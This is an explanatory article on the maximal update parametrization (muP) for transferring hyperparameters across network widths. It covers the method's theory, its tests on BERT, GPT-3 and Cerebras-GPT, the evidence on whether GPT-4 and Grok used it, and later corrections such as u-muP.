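# The adoption of Greg Yang's muP in training large models

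## What muP changes in a network, and its first large test

The maximal update parametrization, written muP or µP, is a set of rules for training neural networks of different sizes. A neural network is a stack of layers, each of which multiplies its input by a grid of numbers called weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps to lower the loss, a measure of the network's error. The settings that developers choose before training are called hyperparameters. One of the most important is the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights. A good learning rate for a small network is often a bad one for a large network, and a developer who can afford to train a large language model only once cannot find the right value by trial and error. muP adjusts the initial weights and learning rates to the size of the network so that hyperparameter values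 found on a small model still work on a large one.

Some developers have trained large models with muP, as the chip company Cerebras did with its open Cerebras-GPT family. Others correct muP's rules first, or don't use them and instead estimate the learning rate from a formula fitted to many small runs.

"Size" here mostly means width, the number of units in a layer. In a transformer, the design behind most large language models, width is the length of the vectors passed between layers. A parametrization is a rule for how initial weights, multipliers and learning rates change as a network gets wider. It need not set their values at any particular width, so "halve the initial variance when the width doubles" is a complete rule. The standard parametrization is the usual defaults in software such as PyTorch, with one learning rate for all layers and no rule for changing it with width.

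Greg Yang developed muP with Edward Hu at Microsoft. He co-founded Elon Musk's company xAI in 2023, and Bloomberg Law reported that he stepped down in January 2026 to become an informal adviser there. His Tensor Programs papers are a mathematical series on how neural networks behave as their width goes to infinity.

Yang and Hu proposed muP in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020), for plain gradient descent only. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) extended the rules to Adam, the optimizer behind most language models, and turned them into a tuning method. Ten people wrote it, five at Microsoft and five at OpenAI (Igor Babuschkin, Szymon Sidor, David Farhi, Nick Ryder and Jakub Pachocki). Its argument for the Adam rules was still informal. Yang and Etai Littwin supplied the theory in *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023).

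### Why the best learning rate shifts with width

Yang and colleagues trained a small image classifier at widths from 256 to 8,192 under the standard parametrization. The best learning rate changed by roughly a factor of ten over that range. The best rate for the narrowest network gave very bad results on the widest, or made its training diverge, with the loss growing rapidly instead of falling. The best rate shifted in the same way for Transformers trained on a small text collection.

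The cause is the way large sums grow. Each unit in a layer adds up n products, where n is the width of the layer below. If the products are random and unrelated, positive and negative ones mostly cancel, and the sum grows only like √n. Initial weights are random, so the usual defaults give them a typical size of 1/√n, which keeps the sum near one. Microsoft's blog post *µTransfer* explains that updates to the weights come from data and contain correlations. Their products tend to have the same sign, so the sum grows like n. A scale that is right for the initial weights is therefore wrong for the updates, and the error grows with width.

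Yang and colleagues show this on a very small network. It has one hidden layer of n units, takes in a single number x and gives out a single number. Its weights are two lists of n numbers, U on the way in and V on the way out, and its output is

f(x) = (V·U) x

where V·U means the sum of the products of matching entries. Under the standard parametrization the entries of U start at a size of about 1 and those of V at about 1/√n, so V·U is about 1 at any width.

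Now take one step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 1. The gradient for V is proportional to U and the gradient for U is proportional to V. The new weights are therefore V + θU and U + θV, where θ is a number that depends on the training example and the error but does not grow with width. Multiplying out gives

f(x) = (V·U + θ U·U + θ V·V + θ² U·V) x

The problem comes from U·U, which is a sum of n squares, each about 1, and so is about n, while the other products stay near 1. The step therefore adds about 256θ to the number that multiplies x at width 256, and about 4,096θ at width 4,096. A learning rate that suited the narrower network is about sixteen times too large for the wider one.

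Dividing the single learning rate by n stops the blow-up, but then U hardly moves at all. Transformers have the same problem with their word embeddings, the vectors that represent words at the input. Under Adam, these move by an amount that does not depend on width, so lowering the learning rate to suit the other layers leaves them almost untrained in a wide model. This is why a standard transformer of width 8,192, even at its best learning rate, did worse than a muP transformer of the same width.

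muP gives each layer its own scale. In the small network, V starts with entries of about 1/n and has a learning rate of 1/n, while U has a learning rate of n. After one step the output is

f(x) = (V·U + (θ/n) U·U + θn V·V + θ² U·V) x

U·U is still about n, but it is now multiplied by 1/n. V·V has shrunk to about 1/n and is multiplied by n. Both terms are therefore about θ at any width, so both layers learn. The method is called maximal update parametrization (muP) because every layer changes as much as it can without making the network unstable.

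A bounded output doesn't by itself prove that the best learning rate stays the same as width grows. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under µP* (Hayou, 2025) gave the first proof of this, for linear networks of any depth trained by gradient descent. Under muP, the best learning rate approaches a fixed value above zero as the width n grows, and after one training step its distance from that value shrinks like 1/√n. Under the standard parametrization, the best rate approaches zero. Real language models are neither linear nor trained by plain gradient descent, and Hayou notes that later tests of muP on language models gave mixed results.

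Yang and colleagues could not explain one of their results. In their experiments, the best learning rate settles at a width where the loss still improves as the model gets wider. Tuning on a small model is useful only because of this, since nobody would need the large model if the loss had stopped improving too.

### The rules for Adam

Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size, so every weight moves by roughly the learning rate, however large or small its gradient. The rules for Adam therefore differ from those in the example above. The table lists Yang and colleagues' version, where η is the base learning rate and fan-in is the number of inputs to each unit in the layer.

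| | Input weights and biases | Hidden weights | Output weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial variance, standard | 1/fan-in | 1/fan-in | 1/fan-in |
| Initial variance, muP | 1/fan-in | 1/fan-in | 1/fan-in² |
| Adam learning rate, standard | η | η | η |
| Adam learning rate, muP | η | η/fan-in | η/fan-in |

The fan-in of hidden and output weights grows with width. The embedding layer's fan-in is the vocabulary size, which doesn't depend on width, so the embedding layer's learning rate stays the same as the model gets wider.

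muP also changes attention, the step in which a transformer compares words with each other. Each comparison multiplies the entries of a "query" vector by those of a "key" vector, both of length d, and adds up the d products. Developers usually divide this sum by √d, which is right when queries and keys are unrelated, as they are at the start of training. Training correlates them, which makes the sum grow in proportion to d, so muP divides by d instead. This matters only if d changes, and many developers, including those of GPT-3, keep d fixed and widen a model by adding more attention units.

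In practice developers apply the rules relative to a base width, at which muP and the standard parametrization coincide. Take a small model of width 256 as the base and a large one of width 4,096, which is 16 times wider. Suppose that a search on the small model finds a best Adam learning rate of 0.008. On the large model:

- The embeddings keep the rate of 0.008.
- The hidden weights get 0.008/16 = 0.0005.
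- The output weights also get 0.0005. Their initial variance is 1/(4,096 × 16), where the standard parametrization would have 1/4,096.
- The initial variance of the hidden weights is 1/4,096, as under the standard parametrization.

Published recipes can look different because the same rules have several equivalent forms. The mup software package released with the 2022 paper keeps the learning rate of the output weights constant and divides the model's output by the width ratio instead. That form lets a model use the same weights for input and output embeddings, as many transformers do. All of these forms are easy to implement incorrectly, so Yang and colleagues suggest training for a few steps at several widths and checking that the average size of each layer's output stays about the same across widths.

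### muTransfer

The tuning method built on these rules is muTransfer. It has three steps:

1. Set up the large model, called the target, in muP.
2. Tune the hyperparameters on a smaller version of it, called the proxy.
3. Copy the best settings to the target, without tuning the target at all.

The settings that carry over include the learning rate and its schedule, the scale of the initial weights, the multipliers on particular layers and Adam's internal constants.

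The theory supports transferring settings across width only. For depth (the number of layers), batch size, sequence length and training length, Yang and colleagues relied on experiments, mostly on small transformers. Settings generally carried over once the proxy passed some minimum size, for instance a width of 256, a depth of 4 and 5,000 training steps. Transfer was least reliable across depth. The best scale for the initial weights did not carry over well from shallow to deep models, and transfer failed for transformers that normalize after each block rather than before it.

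The method does not cover weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training, or dropout, which switches off random units. Both mainly stop a model from memorizing its data, and the amount a model needs depends on the size of the dataset as well as the model, while muP's rules depend only on width. For the same reason, Yang and colleagues did not recommend muTransfer for finetuning, the further training of a finished model on a small dataset. Weight decay has turned out to matter more than its exclusion suggests. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) points to recent findings that muTransfer works mainly early in training, and that developers have to adjust weight decay to keep it working later.

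### The tests on BERT and GPT-3

The best-controlled test in the 2022 paper is one of the smallest. Yang and colleagues compared two ways of tuning a translation model with 40 million parameters (its weights and other learned numbers), giving each the same amount of computing. That allowed 5 attempts at tuning the model directly, or 64 with muTransfer, which here meant tuning a proxy a quarter as wide and copying its settings to the full model. Over 25 repetitions of the whole search, the median translation score was 35.33 with muTransfer and 35.00 with direct tuning. Copying settings from the small model without muP made training diverge.

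They then tested BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They tried 256 combinations of settings on a proxy with 13 million parameters and copied the best one to both the 110-million and the 350-million-parameter versions. The search took about as much compute as training the larger version once. The larger model reached a test loss of 1.683, against 1.731 with the published settings from Megatron, Nvidia's training code, and the smaller reached 1.970 against 1.995. Here the comparison is with settings that others had already tuned well, not with a rival search using the same amount of compute.

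The test with OpenAI used the version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters and a width of 4,096. The proxy was 168 times smaller, with about 40 million parameters and a width of 256. The team tried 467 random combinations of settings on it, 350 on 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and 117 on 16 billion. About a fifth of these runs diverged. The learning rate and the scale of the initial weights made the most difference, and most of the other settings hardly mattered.

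Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens. By this measure, the proxy runs come to 40 million × (350 × 4 billion + 117 × 16 billion), and the target run comes to 6.7 billion × 300 billion. The ratio is about 0.065, which Yang and colleagues give as 7%.

The muP model finished with a validation loss of 1.98, measured on text held out of training. OpenAI's code had changed since the original GPT-3, so the team also retrained the 6.7-billion-parameter model with its original settings for comparison, and it finished at 2.03. Across the full set of tasks, the muP model performed about as well as the original 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 model.

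Results were more mixed on tasks where the prompt includes a few worked examples, but the muP model still beat the retrained baseline on 28 of 32. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, it scored 72.4% against 66.4%. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, it scored 74.7% against 77.1%, although it had beaten the baseline there with one example or none. It also did worse on three small language-understanding tests, CB, RTE and WiC. Yang and colleagues warn that these scores vary a good deal by chance.

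The larger problem is that the two models differed in more than their hyperparameters. The muP model used relative attention, which encodes how far apart two words are. The baseline was supposed to use it too, but by mistake it used the older absolute attention, which encodes each word's position in the text. The team noticed only after all the experiments were finished. The models also differed in numerical precision. The muP model diverged repeatedly in FP16, a 16-bit number format, because some values in the gradient calculation were too small for the format to represent. The team switched it to the 32-bit format FP32 but left the baseline in FP16 because it lacked the resources to rerun it. The learning-rate schedules differed as well, but the muP model's schedule came from the proxy, so that difference can fairly be counted as part of the method.

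Either accident could account for some of the gap between 1.98 and 2.03, and no run separates their effects from that of better tuning. So the gap is weak evidence that muP makes a better model. The test is much stronger evidence that settings found on a model 168 times smaller, with at most about a nineteenth of the training text, can produce a good model at 6.7 billion parameters. Even that result required switching to FP32, which is slower, and the 7% figure doesn't include the slowdown. Later versions of muP addressed the problem with low precision.

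## The case for using muP: open models and the evidence on frontier labs

The main attraction of muP is that tuning takes little compute, which matters more as models get bigger. The largest open models, whose weights anyone can download, have more than a trillion parameters, and tuning one directly would take an impractical amount of compute. For this reason, *μ-Parameterization for Mixture of Experts* (Małaśnicki, Ciebiera and colleagues, 2025) describes muTransfer as "becoming a key technique". Developers who use muP also report that training is more stable and that they can predict a large model's loss more accurately from small models. Cerebras tested these claims in 2023 on a family of open models and published every model's loss, so others can check its conclusions.

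### Cerebras-GPT

For *Cerebras-GPT* (2023), Dey, Gosal and colleagues trained two sets of models on the Pile, a public collection of text. The main set had seven models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters, in the standard parametrization. The second set repeated the five smallest sizes, up to 2.7 billion, in muP. They trained every model on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier work at DeepMind had found to be roughly optimal for a fixed amount of compute.

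To tune the muP models, the team tried 200 random combinations of settings on a proxy with 40 million parameters and a width of 256. The best combination, which the team used for all five models, had a base learning rate of 0.006, close to the value Yang and colleagues had used. The largest model was ten times as wide as the proxy, so its hidden weights trained at 0.0006 and its embeddings at 0.006. The standard model of the same size used 0.0002 for every layer.

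The search took about 7.5% as much compute as training the 2.7-billion-parameter muP model, or 5.6% as much as training all five, according to Dey and colleagues' formula for counting operations. Multiplying parameters by tokens gives only about 3% for the largest model, but that estimate omits most of the attention computation, which accounts for over half the compute used by such a narrow proxy.

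Training was also more stable with muP. As the standard models grew, settings borrowed from earlier work could make training unstable. Under muP, the sizes of weights and gradients behaved similarly at every scale. But muP wasn't the only reason training went smoothly, because Cerebras also trained all its released models in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that covers a much wider range of values than FP16, the format in which the muP version of GPT-3 had diverged.

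Dey and colleagues fitted a curve to the standard models' losses and measured how far each model's loss was from it. The muP models' losses were on average 0.43% below the curve. The standard deviation was 0.04% for the muP models and 0.66% for the standard models. The muP models also scored 1.7% higher on average, in relative terms, on a set of common-sense and language tasks.

These figures flatter muP somewhat. The table compares each muP model with the standard model of the same size instead of with the curve.

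| Parameters | Test loss, standard | Test loss, muP | Change with muP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 million | 2.608 | 2.588 | −0.8% |
| 256 million | 2.349 | 2.359 | +0.4% |
| 590 million | 2.181 | 2.155 | −1.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 1.997 | 1.984 | −0.7% |
| 2.7 billion | 1.834 | 1.846 | +0.7% |

The average improvement is about 0.3%, and muP did worse at two of the five sizes, including the largest. Dey and colleagues think they were "just lucky" with the settings of the standard 2.7-billion-parameter model, which did much better than the curve predicted. They may be right, but five pairs of models with such uneven differences can't establish a gain of 0.3%.

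The comparison wasn't quite even, either. The standard models used learning rates from earlier work, while the muP models were tuned with a 200-run search. A defender of muP could fairly reply that the search belongs in the comparison, because muP makes it practical. The two largest pairs also differed in their learning-rate schedules. The standard models used cosine decay and the muP models used linear decay, which Dey and colleagues found tends to work better.

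Luck probably contributed to the muP models' scatter of only 0.04%. Dey and colleagues estimate that loss varies by about 0.35% between runs that differ only in their random seeds, which determine the initial weights and the order of the data. If the muP runs were independent and equally noisy, five of them would show a scatter as low as 0.04% less than one time in a thousand. The standard models' scatter of 0.66% is more than seeds are likely to explain, so inconsistent settings probably made their losses more erratic. If seeds alone cause a scatter of 0.35%, muP could have roughly halved the scatter, but not cut it by a factor of sixteen.

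Forecasting was also possible with the standard parametrization. Cerebras used standard models of up to 6.7 billion parameters to predict the loss of the 13-billion-parameter model to within 0.5%. This was a fairly short extrapolation, because the 13-billion-parameter run used less than four times the compute of the largest run in the fit. Cerebras trained no muP model above 2.7 billion parameters in this family, so there is no muP forecast at that size to compare.

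### Why adoption was limited

A year and a half later, muP was still far from standard practice. In September 2024, the research group EleutherAI and Cerebras published a guide to muP, in which they blamed its limited adoption on complicated mathematics and the difficulty of implementing it. Research groups often build on large, complex training programs such as Nvidia's Megatron-LM, and the original mup package is hard to fit into them. Cerebras found it simpler to change the relevant lines of its own code. Its training software now offers muP as a group of settings. The user enters the proxy's width, and the software scales the learning rates.

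The guide shows how easily a partial implementation can look correct. EleutherAI and Cerebras trained two-layer models of several widths for ten steps and added muP's changes one at a time:

- With only the new initial weights, the hidden layers' outputs started at the same size at every width, but grew with width after the first update.
- Scaling the hidden learning rate as well fixed the hidden layers but not the model's final output.
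- Dividing the final output by the square root of the width ratio worked at the start of training and failed a few steps later.
- Dividing it by the full ratio kept everything steady.

A developer who left out muP's change to attention would still pass this test, because the change made almost no difference within ten steps.

Another obstacle is that muP's rules can be hard to derive for a new architecture, as Chickering, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *GQA-μP*. Their example is grouped-query attention, in which several query vectors share one key to save memory. Many language models already used it, but Chickering, Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier derivation of its muP rules.

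EleutherAI and Cerebras advise repeating the tuning after any change to the architecture, the vocabulary size or the learning-rate schedule. They recommend a proxy model of width 256, about as deep as the target model and trained on 20 tokens per parameter. The proxy's batch, the amount of text it processes before each update, also needs to be large enough. Otherwise, the learning rate found on the proxy won't be the best one for a large model that trains with bigger batches.

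For their most interesting argument for muP, they plotted the learning rates of well-known models trained without it, including GPT-3, LLaMA, Gopher and Chinchilla, against width. The rates fall roughly in proportion to 1/width, which matches muP's rule for hidden weights. Developers had arrived at something like this rule through years of expensive trial and error, and many had copied the settings of an earlier model of similar size. The largest models depart somewhat from the trend, perhaps because tuning them properly was too expensive. But the plot also shows that developers got reasonably close to muP's learning rates without using it, which limits how much they could have gained from it.

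The guide also describes a later model with 3 billion parameters. The team compared training recipes at 111 million parameters and applied what it learned to the larger model, which performed about as well as 7-billion-parameter models of its time with 3.3 times less training compute. This result supports experimenting on small models, and muP makes such experiments more reliable. It is unclear how much of the saving came from muP, because the whole recipe differed from those of the 7-billion-parameter models.

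### How OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss

Among the leading closed labs, OpenAI has given the most detailed public account of forecasting a model's loss. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company predicted the final loss shortly after training began, without using any results from the run itself. It trained smaller models by the same method, each with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute, and fitted this formula to their losses:

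L(C) = aC^b + c

C is the training compute, in units that make GPT-4's compute equal to 1. The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows. The constant c is the irreducible loss, which remains however much compute is used because text is never perfectly predictable. Fitting the formula means choosing the a, b and c that bring it closest to the small models' losses. Because C is 1 for GPT-4, its predicted loss is a + c. OpenAI measured the loss on internal code that was not in the training data, and the prediction was very accurate.

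Such a fit treats compute as the only thing that separates one run from another. A small model with a badly chosen learning rate breaks that assumption, and extrapolation magnifies the damage. Subtracting c and taking logarithms turns the formula into a straight line:

log(L − c) = log a + b log C

Suppose c is known and a developer draws this line through two runs, one with a millionth of GPT-4's compute and one with a ten-thousandth. On a log scale, GPT-4 is three times as far from the smaller run as the larger run is. If poor tuning makes L − c 1% too high in the larger run alone, the line will be about 3% too high at GPT-4's compute.

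Random errors of this type partly cancel across many runs. Copying one learning rate to wider and wider standard models produces errors that grow with model size, and these do not cancel. muP is supposed to prevent them by keeping the small models equally well tuned. Finding the best learning rate separately for each small model would also prevent them, but the developer would still need some way to choose the rate for the large model.

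OpenAI wanted forecasts partly for safety, because developers can make better decisions about alignment and deployment if they know roughly what a model will be able to do before they train it. Loss is a poor guide to this because it measures how well a model predicts text, not what it can do. OpenAI therefore also predicted GPT-4's success rate on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from models trained with at most 1/1,000 of the compute. It set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and recorded its predictions before GPT-4's training finished. The predictions were good for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one.

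The method works only for problems that even the small models sometimes solve. This excludes abilities that appear only in the large model, which are the ones that matter most for safety. Trends can also mislead. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, OpenAI's earlier models had become less accurate as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the pattern. OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remain hard to predict. It planned to record forecasts before future large training runs and hoped that other developers would do the same.

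### Whether GPT-4 used muP

OpenAI did not say how it chose GPT-4's hyperparameters, and it withheld the model's size and training method, citing competition and safety. Its GPT-4 report cites the 2022 muP paper only in the introduction, as one of 34 works cited together on recent progress in language models. Some researchers have taken the citation as a hint that OpenAI used muP, but the group also includes Adafactor, an alternative to Adam, and rival models such as BLOOM and LLaMA, so inclusion is no sign that OpenAI used a work for GPT-4. The report's passage on forecasting cites several papers about how loss falls with compute, but not the muP paper.

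The overlap in people is better evidence. Four of the five OpenAI researchers who co-wrote the muP paper (Sidor, Farhi, Ryder and Pachocki) are also listed as contributors in the GPT-4 report. OpenAI therefore had the expertise, and it had already tried the method on a version of GPT-3. When Microsoft announced muTransfer, it suggested that the technique could speed up research on GPT-3's "potentially larger successors".

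OpenAI says that extensive tuning of a model as large as GPT-4 was not feasible, so it developed "optimization methods that have very predictable behavior across multiple scales". muTransfer was designed to solve the same problem. muP fits OpenAI's description well, but so does a formula that predicts the best learning rate from many small runs. GPT-4 plausibly used muP or something derived from it, though the report does not confirm this.

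### The multipliers in Grok

The evidence on xAI is more direct because the company released the weights of Grok-1 in 2024 and Grok-2 in 2025. Running these models requires certain constants from their design, and some of them appear to come from muP.

| | Grok-1 | Grok-2 | Rule that fits both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width | 6,144 | 8,192 | |
| Multiplier on embeddings | 78.38 | 90.51 | √width |
| Multiplier on the final output | 0.577 | 0.5 | √(2,048/width) |
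| Length of query and key vectors | 128 | 128 | constant |

Attention in Grok-1 uses the usual multiplier, 1/√128 (0.0884), instead of muP's 1/128. The factor 1/√128 occurs twice in the code of vLLM, a software library for running language models, and the two together make 1/128, but only one of them applies to the comparison of queries and keys. The other multiplies the attention layer's output just before a normalization step, which cancels it. The use of the usual multiplier doesn't count against muP, because the query and key vectors have the same length in both models and the choice of rule matters only when that length changes.

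The multiplier on the final output is more informative, since the standard parametrization has none. When a model uses the same weights for its input and output embeddings, as Grok-1 does, muP divides the output by the ratio of the model's width to the base width. With a base width of 2,048, the multiplier would be 1/3 for Grok-1 and 1/4 for Grok-2, but the actual values are the square roots of these numbers.

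The multiplier on the embeddings accounts for the difference. If a developer increases a layer's multiplier by some factor and divides its initial weights and Adam learning rate by the same factor, the model will train in essentially the same way. In the shared-weights form, the embedding multiplier stays constant as the width n grows, and the output multiplier shrinks like 1/n. Multiplying both by √n makes the embedding multiplier grow like √n and the output multiplier shrink like 1/√n, as in Grok. Grok's two constants are therefore what a muP model would have if the embeddings' initial weights and learning rate shrank like 1/√n.

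It is unknown whether they did, because the released code runs the models but does not train them. The embedding multiplier alone would be weak evidence, since the original 2017 transformer also multiplied its embeddings by √width. Two models are also a small sample from which to infer a rule, even if the base width it implies is a round number, 2,048. But an output multiplier that shrinks with width is hard to explain as an ordinary default, and Yang was at xAI when it developed both models. xAI probably trained Grok with muP or a close variant, and the evidence is considerably stronger than it is for GPT-4.

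## The case for correcting muP first: u-muP and later extensions

Some researchers accept muP's principle but argue that the 2022 recipe needs repairs before it suits ordinary language-model training. The early tests did not settle whether it does. Yang and colleagues showed that settings copied from a small proxy produced a good 6.7-billion-parameter model, but they never searched for the best learning rate at that size. The independent researcher Lucas Lingle ran such searches for *An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer* (2024).

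### Features that break the transfer

Lingle trained transformers with widths of 128, 512 and 2,048 on 33 billion tokens each. The largest had 1.2 billion parameters. At each width, Lingle tried five learning rates, each four times the one before. Lingle then repeated these searches, changing one feature of the model or its training at a time.

Under muP, the best learning rate at width 128 was in most cases also the best at width 2,048. This held for a cosine schedule, for newer activation functions such as SwiGLU, and for batches four times smaller or larger. Under the standard parametrization, the best learning rate fell by a factor of at least 16 as width increased over the same range.

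Three common features caused trouble:

- Normalization layers with trainable weights. These layers rescale each vector to a standard size, and in Llama-style models they then multiply each entry by a learned number.
- The usual attention multiplier, 1/√d. In theory the choice shouldn't have mattered, because d stayed the same at every width. Transfer from the narrowest model failed anyway, until Lingle switched to FP32 and averaged three runs.
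- The usual form of weight decay.

muP's own rules cause the problem with weight decay. In AdamW, the common version of Adam with weight decay, each step shrinks the weights by a fraction equal to the learning rate times a decay strength. muP lowers the hidden layers' learning rate as width grows, so the hidden weights of a model 16 times as wide shrink 16 times more slowly. Independent weight decay avoids this by not multiplying the decay strength by the learning rate.

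In the largest test, Lingle trained four models on 190 billion tokens each, using the usual form of weight decay. The table gives their losses at three base learning rates.

| Parameters | Width | Rate 0.004 | Rate 0.016 | Rate 0.063 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 128 | 3.791 | 3.766 | 3.814 |
| 40 million | 512 | 3.016 | 2.983 | 3.004 |
| 600 million | 2,048 | 2.513 | 2.459 | 2.466 |
| 10 billion | 8,192 | 2.238 | 2.167 | 2.169 |

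The middle rate gave the lowest loss at every size, so the best of the three rates for the smallest model was also the best for the largest. But the losses suggest that the best rate drifts somewhat with size. The highest rate is clearly the worst for the smallest model but nearly matches the best rate for the largest. A parabola through each row's three losses puts the best rate roughly 2.4 times higher at 10 billion parameters than at 2 million, a small shift for a 64-fold increase in width. Lingle also found a slight drift in a finer search, and transfer to the largest model improved when the small models were trained without weight decay.

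A team from the chip company Graphcore and the German AI company Aleph Alpha was more critical in *u-μP* (Blake, Eichenberg and colleagues, 2024). They reproduced one of the 2022 demonstrations and got strong transfer, but argued that its setup was unrealistic. The learning rate stayed constant throughout training, and the model went over a small text collection so many times that it began to memorize the text. This made the loss on new text useless as a guide, and the transfer looked better than it was.

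The best learning rate drifted with width when a Llama-style model was trained with a decaying learning rate for less than one pass over a dataset 50 times larger. No single change explained the drift, but the larger dataset and the Llama design contributed most. Blake and colleagues restored transfer across widths by removing the trainable weights from the normalization layers and making weight decay independent of the learning rate. The first change accounted for most of the improvement. It made the loss rise more steeply on either side of the best learning rate, so that rate can be identified more precisely.

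These repairs do little harm to performance, and Lingle's largest muP models did better without trainable normalization weights. But a developer who wants to keep a standard Llama design can't simply add muP and expect the learning rate to transfer.

### How u-muP works

Blake and colleagues also wanted to tune hyperparameters with less compute and make low-precision training easier. Searches under muP had taken hundreds of runs, partly because the best value of one hyperparameter depends on the others. For example, a layer's training depends on the size of its updates relative to its weights, so a developer who doubles the initial weights may also have to double the learning rate.

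Low precision is a problem for muP because muP controls how values change with width but not how large they are to begin with. A model can follow every muP rule and still produce values too small for its number format, as happened in the GPT-3 test. The risk is greater in FP8, since an 8-bit number can take at most 256 values.

u-muP combines muP with unit scaling, an earlier Graphcore method. Unit scaling makes weights, gradients and activations (the outputs of layers) all start with a typical size of 1, near the middle of the range that a number format covers. In a hidden layer of width n, the usual defaults keep the outputs near 1 by starting the weights at 1/√n. Unit scaling instead starts the weights at 1 and multiplies the layer's output by a fixed 1/√n.

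On its own, this change would alter training, because the multiplier also shrinks the effect of every update. u-muP compensates with the same equivalence that connects Grok's multipliers to muP. Dividing a layer's multiplier by some number requires multiplying its initial weights and learning rate by the same number. Under muP, a hidden layer has a multiplier of 1, an initial weight scale of 1/√n and a learning rate of η/n. Dividing the multiplier by √n therefore gives a multiplier of 1/√n, an initial weight scale of 1 and a learning rate of η/√n.

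At width 4,096, for instance, √n is 64. The scale of the initial weights rises from 1/64 to 1, and the learning rate rises from η/4,096 to η/64. The new multiplier of 1/64 cancels both changes.

| | Embeddings | Hidden weights | Output weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier, muP | 1 | 1 | 1/n |
| Multiplier, u-muP | 1 | 1/√n | 1/n |
| Initial size, muP | 1 | 1/√n | 1 |
| Initial size, u-muP | 1 | 1 | 1 |
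| Adam learning rate, muP | η | η/n | η |
| Adam learning rate, u-muP | η/√n | η/√n | η |

The output layer is an exception to unit scaling. Its multiplier of 1/n makes the model's outputs start close to zero when the width n is large. This does no harm because only the loss calculation follows this layer. Aleph Alpha's guide to the method, *In awe at the scale of these tensors*, explains that a multiplier of 1/√n would make the outputs blow up after the first update. But u-muP uses 1/√n at this layer when computing gradients, to keep the gradients of all the earlier layers from becoming tiny. Those gradients are then wrong by a constant factor, which has little effect on Adam's updates.

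u-muP changes muP's rule for the embedding learning rate. muP keeps this rate constant as width grows, but Blake and colleagues found that the best value fell roughly in proportion to 1/√width. With their new rule, a model of width 2,048 reached the same loss as a model of width 4,096 under the old one.

They give no theoretical reason for the rule. muP's other rules come from an analysis of very wide networks, which gives developers some reason to trust them beyond the widths anyone has tested, but this one was fitted to widths between 128 and 4,096 and has no such support. The models were also far from fully trained. The widest had 1.07 billion parameters and was trained on about 134 million tokens, or one token for every eight parameters, while Cerebras used 20 tokens for every parameter.

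### Results of u-muP

u-muP drops the initial weight scale and the base width as hyperparameters. Besides the learning rate, it leaves a few multipliers attached to operations such as attention, all with a default of 1. On a proxy with 19.5 million parameters, Blake and colleagues got close to the best loss with nine runs that varied only the learning rate. For comparison, they ran random searches of 339 runs. Under muP, tuning the learning rate alone was not enough.

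u-muP's hyperparameters also depended less on each other than muP's did. To measure this, the team set one hyperparameter to a poor value, found the best value of a second, and then combined that second value with the best value of the first. Loss increased by an average of 0.03 under muP and 0.005 under u-muP. The team calls this increase "transfer error", but it was measured within one model and does not measure transfer between model sizes. The low error under u-muP means that a developer can tune its hyperparameters one at a time.

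Nine runs would probably not have been enough for the team's larger models. Results from a proxy of width 512 were noisy, so the team doubled its width. The best learning rate was four times as high as in the small experiments. The best setting for the strength of attention relative to the feed-forward layers was a quarter of its default, which a search over learning rates alone would have missed. The data, batch size and training length had all changed, so these results don't contradict transfer across width, but they do show that u-muP's defaults are not always close to the best values.

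The team then trained models with about 1, 3 and 7 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens each. About 70% of the matrix multiplications in each transformer block ran in FP8 after a simple conversion, without the repeated measuring and rescaling that other FP8 methods do during training. The remaining multiplications stayed in bfloat16 because unit scaling sets the size of the numbers only at the start, and the inputs to two layers in each block grew too large for FP8 as training went on.

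The FP8 models' losses closely matched those of bfloat16 versions, so u-muP largely solved the precision problem of the 2022 recipe. It is less clear whether u-muP also saves time. Nvidia's H100 chips can in theory multiply FP8 numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones, but Aleph Alpha postponed the engineering needed to fully exploit this.

The table compares the 7-billion-parameter models on six tests, with scores in percent.

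| Test | Standard, bfloat16 | u-muP, bfloat16 | u-muP, FP8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 29.6 | 29.0 | 31.2 |
| HellaSwag | 52.4 | 53.4 | 53.4 |
| OpenBookQA | 27.8 | 31.6 | 29.6 |
| PIQA | 76.5 | 77.1 | 77.6 |
| TriviaQA | 22.2 | 23.4 | 21.3 |
| WinoGrande | 63.3 | 63.7 | 65.7 |

Both u-muP models average about one point more than the standard model. This is weak evidence that they are better, because the two u-muP models differ only in precision, yet they score about two points apart on four of the six tests, with each ahead on some of them. The u-muP models also had a higher training loss than the standard ones for most of the run and caught up only towards the end.

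The baseline was reasonable. Its learning rate followed Meta's Llama 3 recipe and fell in proportion to 1/width, which is already muP's rule for hidden weights. Blake, Eichenberg and colleagues (2025) add in the conference version of the paper that the baseline used the usual weight decay and trainable normalization weights. The comparison is thus between two complete training recipes. The team trained no plain muP model at these sizes, so the evidence that u-muP improves on muP comes from the small experiments.

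Aleph Alpha has added u-muP to Scaling, its code for training large models, and advises users to tune at least the learning rate and the attention setting. In 2025, Narayan and colleagues proposed a simpler version of u-muP that also works in low precision, according to Chickering and colleagues.

### New architectures and optimizers

Other work has extended muP to choices that the 2022 rules did not cover, starting with depth. A transformer adds each layer's output to a running total, so the total can grow with the number of layers L. An early extension by Yang and others multiplied each layer's output by 1/√L, but its theory did not cover the two-layer blocks that transformers use. u-muP adopted this rule, but its learning rate still transferred less well across depth than across other dimensions.

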